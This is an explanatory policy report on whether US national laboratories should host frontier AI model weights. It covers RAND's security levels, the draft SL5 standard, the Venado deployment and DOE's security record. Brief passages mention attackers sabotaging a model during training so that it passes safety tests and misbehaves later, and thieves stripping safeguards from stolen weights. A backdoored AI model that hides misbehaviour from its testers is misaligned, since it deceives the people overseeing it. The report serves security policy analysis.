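# Should US Department of Energy national laboratories host frontier AI computing and model weights?

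## What secure hosting means, and what RAND's security levels require

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories, which do research for the government in fields from particle physics to nuclear weapons. Some people argue that the government should store and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models, at these laboratories, and perhaps train them there too. They worry mainly that a foreign state could steal the models, and the laboratories have guarded nuclear weapons designs since the 1940s.

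A thief would try to copy the file containing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. The weights hold most of what the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a nonprofit research organization, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model (inference) costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who stole the weights would pay only for inference. Training costs have since risen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that a theft could erase years of technological lead.

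Developers also build many of a model's safeguards, such as limits on what it will help with, into the weights. Someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards and pass the altered model on. The developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights. By RAND's count, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time had leaked by 2024, and arguably two had.

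The laboratories differ widely in how much classified work they do, so a hosting plan that would suit Lawrence Livermore might suit Lawrence Berkeley badly. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. They run classified computers, and many of their staff hold security clearances. Most of the other fourteen, such as Argonne and Berkeley, do mainly open science. Their researchers publish, and outside scientists, many from abroad, come to use the equipment.

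### Three different arrangements

"Hosting AI at the national laboratories" can mean any of three things, which protect different things and cost very different amounts.

In the smallest version, an AI company gives a laboratory a copy of a finished model, and the laboratory runs it on a computer attached to a classified network, as Los Alamos has done with OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer. Weapons scientists can then use the model on secret material. The company still keeps its other copies and trains new models in its own data centers. Those copies are no safer than before, and RAND points out that securing one copy well does little good if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

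A government-owned facility would be a much larger undertaking. The government would construct a new building designed from the start to prevent the theft of weights, and would run frontier models there and perhaps train them. Sella Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, has since called for a national effort to reach the highest level of protection in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo treats the security of AI systems as a national concern because the economy, defense and critical infrastructure increasingly depend on them.

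Under a land lease, a private developer builds and operates a data center on DOE property. DOE selected four sites for this in 2025. The developer gets land and possibly easier access to power. Unless the lease sets security terms, the tenant decides how well to protect the model weights, so a lease alone does not provide secure hosting.

### How RAND arrived at its security levels

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from RAND's 2024 report, in which Nevo and five co-authors set out to describe what an AI company would have to do to protect its weights from attackers of increasing strength. They interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government national security personnel, six worked in the information security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier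 developers, and two specialized in insider threats. They also drew on academic papers, company security reports, government guidance and press accounts of past breaches.

From these they compiled 38 "attack vectors", meaning distinct routes to the weights. They kept a route on the list if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

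- running unauthorized code (four routes)
- compromising existing credentials (four)
- undermining the access control system (four)
- bypassing the main security system (three)
- attacks specific to AI (five)
- nontrivial access to data or networks (three)
- unauthorized physical access (seven)
- supply chain attacks (three)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (five)

Fifteen of the 38 thus run through buildings, suppliers or people, where better software is of limited help.

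The experts then estimated how likely a single operation using each route was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defenses. Scores ran from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). For the strongest state attackers, all five human intelligence routes scored 5. Eight routes were probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that defends itself well against criminals can still be vulnerable to states through these eight.

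RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacities" and defined a security level (SL) to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
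| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, and reserves SL5 for the handful of operations each state cares about most. The SL5 definition is also more cautious than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers.

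That caution reflects the experts' disagreement about state attackers. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The scores are a rough center of expert opinion and are not based on trials. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for calibration and explicitly not as a standard.

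### What SL5 asks for

The levels are cumulative, so an organization at SL5 also has every measure from SL1 to SL4 in place.

The weights used for training and most research are kept on a network cut off from the outside world. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and the total leaving by all routes may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a thief who had defeated every other control would still need 20 months to take out one terabyte. For serving users, RAND instead proposes tamperproof devices that hold the weights, answer queries and allow limited further training, but cannot release the file. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

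The buildings need several armed guards and electronic security at all times. Nobody, whatever their rank, may work with the system alone. Staff must inspect the equipment for tampering frequently, for example every week. Overall, protection should match what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, its label for some of its most closely held intelligence, though in RAND's view the site does not need government accreditation.

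Many of the rules about people start at lower security levels. SL3 allows at most 20 people to copy the weights and at most 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. How far to cut these numbers was one of the experts' sharper disputes, and some wanted them in the low tens. SL4 adds a security team of about 100 and a reliability program for everyone with direct access, similar to the Defense Department's program for people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, senior officials and others who handle sensitive material also get physical protection and counterintelligence support.

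For hardware, the organization either develops its own components or buys from suppliers vetted by a highly reliable source. RAND suggests that the national security community could provide a short list of suppliers. Engineers formally verify the most critical parts, proving mathematically that they behave as designed. They also guard against information leaking through side effects such as timing or electromagnetic emissions. The whole system has eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4, and each layer is meant to hold if all the others fail.

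These security measures make work slower and less convenient. For instance, if a production system goes down, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault.

### Whether SL5 is achievable, and who would have to help

In 2024 RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It had left out measures that would need novel research, but many of the rest still had to be developed, and some could take years, though RAND didn't say how many. It also thought a company would likely need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place.

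RAND wrote its report for AI companies, about steps they could take themselves, and put further government action outside its scope. The report did not recommend keeping weights at national laboratories, though advocates often cite it in support of that idea. The outside help it mentions is lists of trusted suppliers, counterintelligence support, and advice on tamperproof enclosures. The weapons laboratories might be well placed to give some of this help, but that would need separate evidence.

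A network being classified is not enough for it to meet SL5. Operators of many Secret and Top Secret networks run automated tests to check that nothing on them can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year.

AI companies have aimed lower so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic then applied to its more capable models. That standard, which is close to SL3, was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by states.

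RAND's view on securing inference has changed since 2024. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), builders could use proven technology to construct an SL5 facility for running finished models today. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Because such centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND urges interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim that such a facility could be built today rests on engineering analysis and not yet on a working building.

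Training is harder to secure because researchers change their code constantly and carry valuable knowledge in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with that knowledge separately and counts 44 routes by which others could obtain it. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough, and storing the weights securely would leave most of those routes open.

### The 2026 draft standard

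RAND's benchmark leaves many details unspecified. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns its top level, SL5, into requirements that an engineer could build to. The standard was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on items that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It adds to an existing federal catalog of security controls, NIST SP 800-53.

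Its central idea is the "weight enclave", an isolated zone inside a larger network that itself has no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The operator sets the limit according to the model's size, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile even if nobody noticed the attempt. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output legitimate users need.

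Each enclave must fit inside one facility, no network may join two enclaves directly, and any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might prevent developers from spreading a training run over several sites, as some now do. A government facility built to this draft would probably have to hold an entire training run.

The room requirements come from the US intelligence community's rules for handling its most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, windows are prohibited except where safety codes require them, and wireless devices are banned. The racks that process protected models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that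 clearance needs an escort.

A secure building would still need secure chips, and the chips now on sale are not secure enough. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, memory isolation depends on the host computer's main processor, not the AI chip, and manufacturers do not design their chips' protections to withstand physical attack. Buyers have to press for stronger protections before a chip's design is final.

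Thiergart and colleagues do not propose DOE laboratories as sites, but they identify areas where a private company may be unable to reach SL5 alone. The most important is vetting. A company can ask employees to fill in a private version of the government's background questionnaire and can interview their references, but it can lawfully check the answers only against sources open to private employers. The draft's first open question is whether this is enough against a determined intelligence service, or whether companies need classified contracts or new legal authority. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure how much assurance a company's own certification of its secure rooms provides compared with government accreditation.

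## The case for using the national laboratories

The case for hosting frontier models at the national laboratories starts with the risk of espionage. Its supporters expect foreign states to try hard to steal the weights, and they doubt that AI companies have the means or the incentive to stop them. They conclude that the government should step in, because it has long experience guarding secrets that other states want. Many writers call for government involvement on these grounds, but only some suggest that DOE should provide the facility.

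### Why a state would want the weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, set out the argument at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to become every intelligence agency's top priority once governments grasp how powerful it will be. States and less advanced attackers have already infiltrated an isolated nuclear weapons program, modified Google's source code and taken 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The last example counts against entrusting weights to the government, and Aschenbrenner admits that its security record is imperfect.

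Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. A rival could use it to automate its own research, and any US lead would vanish. He thought stealing GPT-4 in 2024 would have gained China little, but argued for starting work on strong protection at once because it takes years to build.

A company's most capable models are often ones it has not yet released. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, warns that Chinese developers could use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper models with similar abilities, a technique called distillation, and so get around US limits on chip exports. It also warns that attackers could sabotage a model during training so that it passes its safety tests and misbehaves later.

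Events in 2026 have made this concern more concrete. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Withholding the methods would do less good if a foreign state had the weights, because it could use the same model to look for the same weaknesses.

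Someone who stole a model's weights could also bypass limits on who may use it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest abilities in that area.

Evidence that states have already stolen frontier weights is much weaker. The Cipher Brief cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and the 2024 prosecution of a former Google employee over AI trade secrets. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), relies on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found weaknesses at every stage of model development. Some attacks that could paralyze a data center would cost less than $20,000.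 Arnold thinks Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important intellectual property, including weights. These sources include no confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model, though an intelligence service that stole one would try to keep the theft secret.

### Why companies might not protect them well enough

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Sella Nevo, 2025, for the think tank Institute for Progress, or IFP) gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state hides in a model for use in wartime does not reduce the company's peacetime profits. Second, companies compete closely, so one that slows its work to improve security may fall behind rivals that do not.

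Aschenbrenner illustrates the second point with a hypothetical security program that slows research by 10 percent. The slowdown might be bad for a single company, but Aschenbrenner thinks the country would be better off keeping an advantage that grows at 90 percent of its former speed than losing all of it to theft. This comparison assumes that China would steal everything without the program.

Opponents of regulation are right that companies have an incentive to protect such valuable property, but Nevo's argument requires only that the country would lose more than the company. That seems likely for a model with military uses.

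Companies' published commitments partly support the argument. In 2025 IFP pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security, enough to stop opportunistic professionals, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had made no specific security commitment for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic's standard at the time was close to SL3. Companies may have improved their security since, but apparently not to SL5, which the task force behind the 2026 draft standard still describes as a goal for later in the decade.

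Even a willing company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as the government can, or threaten them with prison for leaking state secrets, and it has less experience of how intelligence services operate. Aschenbrenner quotes a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort if it made the theft its top priority, and that lowering the chance to below 10 percent would take something like a government project. Aschenbrenner does not name the expert or explain how the expert reached the estimate, so it deserves limited weight.

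Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about stopping ordinary economic espionage. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and AI companies could copy their methods. On this view, companies need the government mainly to withstand states' highest-priority operations, which SL5 is meant to address.

### Who actually proposes DOE

Aschenbrenner wants data centers with no outside connections and guards comparable to those at the most secure military bases. Researchers would hold clearances and work in rooms approved for top-secret material, and the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would regularly try to break in. These measures require government-grade security, but none of them requires a DOE site.

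Arnold's plan would regulate models according to how dangerous they are. Developers of low-risk models would face almost no rules. For high-risk models, Arnold wants government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models as state secrets. DOE's only role would be as one of several agencies on a task force that decides which models belong in which risk tier. A company could own an audited data center, so this plan does not require a national laboratory either.

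The Cipher Brief piece is mainly about sharing intelligence with companies and giving one federal agency the lead. It mentions a DOE program that shares cyber threat information with electricity companies, but only as a model for similar services for AI developers.

Nevo's essay gives DOE a larger part. It describes a two- to three-year national program, which the White House would coordinate, covering software, hardware, staff, facilities and joint security operations. For facilities, Nevo starts from the claim that "no existing facility or security plan" can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. That includes the national laboratories as they stand. Nevo therefore proposes to build up to a new kind of facility in stages:

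- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a Commerce Department body), the Defense Department and DOE would study whether an SL5 data center is feasible. They would check whether the government could convert an existing government or commercial site, and work out construction requirements and legal authority.
- Defense or DOE would then fund or run small pilot facilities for inference only. Engineers would use them to test equipment and train staff. The pilots could also serve government users, and could take in a model in an emergency if its developer discovered after training that it needed much stronger protection.
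- If the pilots succeeded, Defense or DOE would lead the construction of full-scale facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The government would own the full-scale facilities and run them through partnerships with private organizations, as DOE does with its laboratories. For example, a contractor called Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for NNSA. An AI facility run this way could employ people with industry experience while the government kept control of the site.

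Nevo leaves open whether DOE or the Department of Defense should be in charge. The essay also assigns physical security to Defense and counterintelligence to the intelligence agencies, though advocates count both among the laboratories' strengths. It borrows little from DOE beyond a way of managing a facility.

Much of the program would also protect weights that stay with companies. The NSA would help developers find flaws in their software, and other agencies would design better background checks for AI staff, perhaps with changes to employment law. Every three months, government hackers would attack important AI systems using methods that commercial testers cannot match. Nevo aims to have strong protections ready in case the country needs them, without committing it to use all of them immediately.

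### What the laboratories could supply

The case for DOE in particular has to rest on what its laboratories already have. Most of the assets described below are at the three NNSA laboratories.

| What the laboratories have | SL5 measure it would help with | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded sites | Armed guards and electronic security at all times | Shielded rooms large enough for the AI hardware |
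| Cleared staff, and a government process for clearing more | Strict vetting of everyone near the weights | Clearances for the AI company's engineers |
| Classified networks | Keeping the weights off the internet | A hardware limit on how much data can leave |
| Counterintelligence support | Protecting staff from bribery, extortion and recruitment | Protection for company researchers who work elsewhere |

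The laboratories are most useful against theft of model weights through physical access or human intelligence. RAND lists twelve such routes. A laboratory could help with all of them from the outset, and a commercial developer would find several hard to block alone. A laboratory's classified networks would also help with some of the other routes on RAND's list.

The laboratories have no ready solution to weaknesses in AI chips because they buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer runs on Nvidia processors, and in July 2026 NNSA announced plans for two successors, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Someone would also have to develop the tamperproof devices and carry out the formal verification that RAND calls for at SL5. The laboratories' scientists might contribute to that research, but guarding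 the site would not replace it.

The laboratories are also short of frontier AI expertise. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that the laboratory was not a leader in this field. A laboratory that hosted frontier training would need many of the AI company's engineers on site, each a possible target for a foreign intelligence service.

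### OpenAI's model on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory has already tried hosting on a small scale. On January 30, 2025, it announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and later move Venado to a classified network. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* named Microsoft as a partner in the work.

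Vox reported that OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model. Carrying the weights on physical media avoided sending them over the internet, but they still left OpenAI's premises, and two organizations then had a copy to protect.

Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. The laboratory then moved Venado to the classified network so that they could use the model for nuclear weapons work. Vox dates the move to August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory, in an announcement on August 28, said only that it had happened earlier that year. By then o3 was running on Venado, and the laboratory planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

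Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start and that people came to depend on it surprisingly fast. But moving Venado to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects. This was a major reason Los Alamos ordered both Mission, for weapons research, and Vision, for less sensitive science. Other laboratories might also need separate machines to keep AI available to scientists without clearances.

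Venado shows that an AI company will deliver its weights to a laboratory under guard, and that the laboratory can make the model useful on a classified network. It is weaker evidence that laboratories can protect unreleased models. OpenAI had started selling o3 in April 2025, the month before it delivered the weights, and it kept its own copies. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine a graphics processor with a conventional one, far fewer processors than companies use to train a frontier model. Los Alamos obtained a research tool and did not need to make Venado secure enough to protect OpenAI's most valuable work.

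### The classified cloud and the 2026 executive order

NNSA has since gone further in letting private companies handle its own secrets. In June 2026 it announced a cloud computing service, developed with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information. It was the first cloud service authorized for such data across the NNSA enterprise. Laboratories and weapons plants at different sites can use it to share design tools and run simulations. It will also support NNSA's part of the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI.

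Advocates of hosting can cite the cloud service as proof that NNSA knows how to set security rules for a large technology company. Opponents can answer that if Amazon can run a service secure enough for nuclear weapons data, the government might be able to protect AI models through similar contracts, without putting them in a laboratory. Both arguments are weaker because NNSA designed the service for its own work and approved it for Secret information, whereas RAND compares SL5 with the protection of Top Secret intelligence.

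Federal policy on unreleased models has so far given the main role to the NSA. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the NSA's director decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials must offer developers a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the model against hackers, insiders and misuse of the developer's intellectual property. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licensing scheme.

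The order does not mention DOE, and it does not require a company to hand over weights, since officials could test a model through an account on the company's own computers. If companies did provide copies, the government would need somewhere secure to keep them, and the NNSA laboratories and the NSA's own facilities would both be plausible places.

The order's critics have not necessarily looked to DOE either. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu suggests bringing in independent, government-funded research centers. Liu's examples are MITRE's national security center, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which all already have secure facilities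 and Defense Department contracts.

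## The case against, and the replies to it

Advocates of hosting point to the laboratories' decades of guarding nuclear secrets. Critics answer that DOE has often guarded those secrets badly, and that even if a laboratory were secure, many copies of a model and most of the knowledge behind it would remain elsewhere.

### DOE's security record

In March 1999, President Clinton ordered a review of security at the laboratories amid allegations that foreign states had obtained nuclear weapons technology from them. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) reported that DOE combined some of America's best science with "the worst security record on secrecy" its members had ever encountered. Reviewers had been giving DOE similar warnings for 25 years. Officials tended to wait for reformers to leave, and DOE had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years.

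The board found the main weaknesses in personnel vetting, information security and counterintelligence, and thought much better of the laboratories' guards, fences and sensors. *Management and Planning*, a chapter of the same report, gives examples. One laboratory had granted clearances for nuclear weapons data to more than 2,000 employees who did not need classified information. Staff had sent classified information through unclassified email, and someone at Los Alamos had moved classified weapons codes onto an unclassified computer.

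Even so, the board found hard evidence of only sporadic penetrations by foreign intelligence services, and could not establish how much damage they had done. Its findings support the advocates' view that the laboratories can stop a physical break-in, but give less support to their view that the laboratories would also help against bribery, recruitment and careless talk.

In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared at Los Alamos and later turned up, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). Some years afterwards, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in Los Alamos's classified network, Defense Daily reported. These included problems with verifying users' identities, encrypting classified information and monitoring compliance with security rules.

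More recent outside intrusions appear to have stopped short of classified systems, though the evidence is better for some than for others. In 2020, attackers hid malware in an update to SolarWinds network management software. The campaign reached Sandia and Los Alamos, according to E&E News' *‘This is bad.’ Hacking chaos engulfs FERC, DOE, Microsoft*. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), a spokeswoman said investigators had found the malware only on business networks and that it had not affected national security functions. The investigation was continuing at the time, and the statement did not mention classified systems by name.

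In November 2023, the group SiegedSec stole records on 45,047 current and former employees of Idaho National Laboratory and their relatives. Many of the records held Social Security numbers, salaries and bank details, according to The Record's *More than 45,000 affected by cyberattack on Idaho nuclear research lab*. The data came from Oracle HCM, a commercial human resources system outside the laboratory, according to the laboratory's *November 2023 data breach update* (2023). The laboratory said the attackers had not affected its own network, so they had no route from there to classified systems. A foreign intelligence service could still use such records to look for employees with money problems.

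In July 2025, attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document software to break into DOE systems, including some at NNSA. DOE told Reuters that the attack had affected a very small number of systems, The Jerusalem Post reported. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites one unnamed person who knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information at NNSA.

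Auditors continue to find weaknesses in DOE's unclassified systems. They issued 33 cybersecurity findings in fiscal year 2025, including 13 repeated from earlier years, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026). Managers at two locations rejected nine of the recommendations. The year before, DOE had closed only 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, MeriTalk reported.

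The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) summarizes a separate audit, which found that contract terms were outdated and that DOE had no complete inventory of its information systems. The contract terms matter because contractors run most of the laboratories. DOE agreed to make the changes the auditors recommended.

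These audits reveal little about classified networks. DOE's enforcement office opened a more relevant case in September 2025. Its *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) announced an investigation into the processing of classified information on unapproved systems at NNSA's Special Technologies Laboratory in California, which is not one of the 17 national laboratories. The notice did not establish a violation.

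Defenders of the laboratories can point to some improvement. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that DOE had not carried out seven required measures against insider threats, more than eight years after it set up its insider-threat program. Two offices shared responsibility for the program, and DOE had not worked out what staff and money the program needed. DOE rewrote the program's rules in December 2024. By May 2026, GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations and judged the other two partly addressed.

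DOE's failures are also unusually visible because federal auditors publish them. AI companies have no inspector general, so DOE's longer list of known failures does not prove that it is less secure. A new facility with its own network could avoid many of the old systems where auditors find problems, but it would still depend on DOE to vet staff and supervise contractors.

### A larger target beside nuclear work

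Frontier models at a weapons laboratory would give foreign spies a second reason to attack it. Jacob Wentz describes this danger in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but AI training, scientific modeling and shared cloud tools often run on unclassified computers that are less isolated. An attacker who broke in to copy a commercial model might also obtain information related to nuclear work.

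The US government might misread such an attack, because officials often struggle to tell who carried out an intrusion and why. If they found intruders near systems that support the nuclear stockpile, they might conclude that a foreign state was scouting those systems. They could then retaliate more strongly, and with less deliberation, than they would over stolen trade secrets.

Wentz adds that the higher stakes could deter attackers, because a government that wanted to steal a model would have to weigh the risk of a much harsher response. But deterrence works only on attackers who know they are entering a nuclear laboratory's systems and expect the United States to identify them. It would do less to stop a broad campaign that reaches a laboratory along with thousands of other targets. For example, the SharePoint flaw was exploited in a global espionage operation, and teiss reported that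 Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, was also hit.

Wentz gives no example of a government mistaking commercial espionage for an attack on nuclear systems, so it is hard to judge how likely such a mistake is. DOE could reduce the risk by putting an AI facility on a separate site, with its own network, far from weapons work. But DOE would then lose some of the deterrent effect and some of the benefit of sharing guards and cleared staff. Wentz supports partnerships between AI companies and the laboratories, provided they build in security from the start. One proposed safeguard is to keep the most sensitive scientific data inside the laboratories.

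### One vault and many copies

If the laboratories become harder to attack, Wentz expects spies to turn to easier targets that hold the same data, such as companies and cloud providers. Hackers linked to China have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take sensitive data. AI models are especially exposed because a company that sells access to a model may run copies in many data centers, and a thief would need to steal only one of them.

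Suppose a company runs nine commercial copies, each with an independent 5 percent chance of theft in a given year. The chance that all nine stay safe is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63 percent, which leaves a 37 percent chance of at least one theft. Now suppose a laboratory can hold a copy with a 1 percent chance of theft.

| Where the copies are | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
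| Nine commercial data centers | 37.0% |
| Nine commercial data centers and the laboratory | 37.6% |
| Eight commercial data centers and the laboratory | 34.3% |
| The laboratory alone | 1.0% |

The percentages are only illustrative, and real risks would not be independent, because one flaw might expose several sites. If one flaw exposed all nine commercial sites, the chance of a theft would be 5 percent without the laboratory's copy and about 6 percent with it. Either way, an extra copy at a laboratory adds a little risk, however well the laboratory guards it. The large reduction in risk comes only when the laboratory holds the sole copy, and OpenAI's model on Venado was an extra copy.

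Secure storage also cannot stop customers who buy access to a model from using its answers to train an imitation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) mentions OpenAI's suggestion that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with an OpenAI model. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks people sometimes exaggerate what imitation can achieve. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he points out that DeepSeek's model still scored below OpenAI's best on various benchmarks.

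Supporters of hosting can reply that the government need not protect every model. A laboratory could hold the only copies of a model that its developer had not yet released, or that testers had found dangerous after training. IFP's proposed pilot facilities would allow for such an emergency, and RAND recommends its secure inference centers for similarly limited uses. Brundage likewise argues that only a few models will need extreme protection, and that engineers should develop the technology before they do.

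This plan works only if no copy of the weights exists elsewhere. A developer that had trained the model in its own data center would have to move the weights and delete every other version, including those saved partway through training. It would also give up the income from selling access. A foreign state that had already broken in could have copied the weights before the move. Training the model inside the secure facility would avoid this problem, but would require far more people and computing hardware there.

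### Clearances and isolation

Researchers who trained a model at a weapons laboratory would probably need security clearances. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or years. Investigators examine criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and give some applicants a polygraph. Such delays are damaging in a close race. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, Brundage judged that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor.

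Some researchers might never get a clearance. AI Frontiers cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo that found nearly half of top-tier AI researchers came from China. The count covers roughly the top 20 percent of researchers and assigns them to countries by where they earned their undergraduate degrees. It does not show how many work for US companies or have become US citizens, so it does not measure the share of a company's staff that a clearance rule would exclude. Brundage thinks requiring clearances for everyone would be unworkable because so many non-citizens are critical to the leading US companies.

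Researchers might also refuse to work under the conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Livermore, in the San Francisco Bay Area, would probably be easier to staff than Los Alamos, in the mountains of New Mexico.

The laboratories have faced this conflict between security and research before. After the security breaches at the end of the 1990s, the energy secretary asked John Hamre to lead a commission on science and security at the laboratories. Hamre expected to deal mainly with the breaches and DOE's harsh response, but in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology), he describes finding a wider problem that threatened the vitality of science at some of the country's best laboratories. Even the critical 1999 advisory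 board thought that some foreign scientists had made almost irreplaceable contributions.

The strictest rules in RAND's 2026 report on protecting research ideas would go well beyond clearances. They would divide the most sensitive work into sealed compartments and bar researchers from working in more than one. Researchers could not do this work remotely, would face limits on travel, and might have to live on site. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that such measures would be expensive but disagreed about whether the added security was worth it.

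Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would require extreme isolation only for the small groups who work directly with frontier models. Most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights, and RAND's 2024 benchmark already limits that access to a few dozen people. Getting security clearances for them would be far easier than for a whole company.

Nevo's answer is more convincing for running a finished model than for training a new one, because training involves more people and depends on knowledge that the rules for protecting weights do not cover.

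### Computing scale and research know-how

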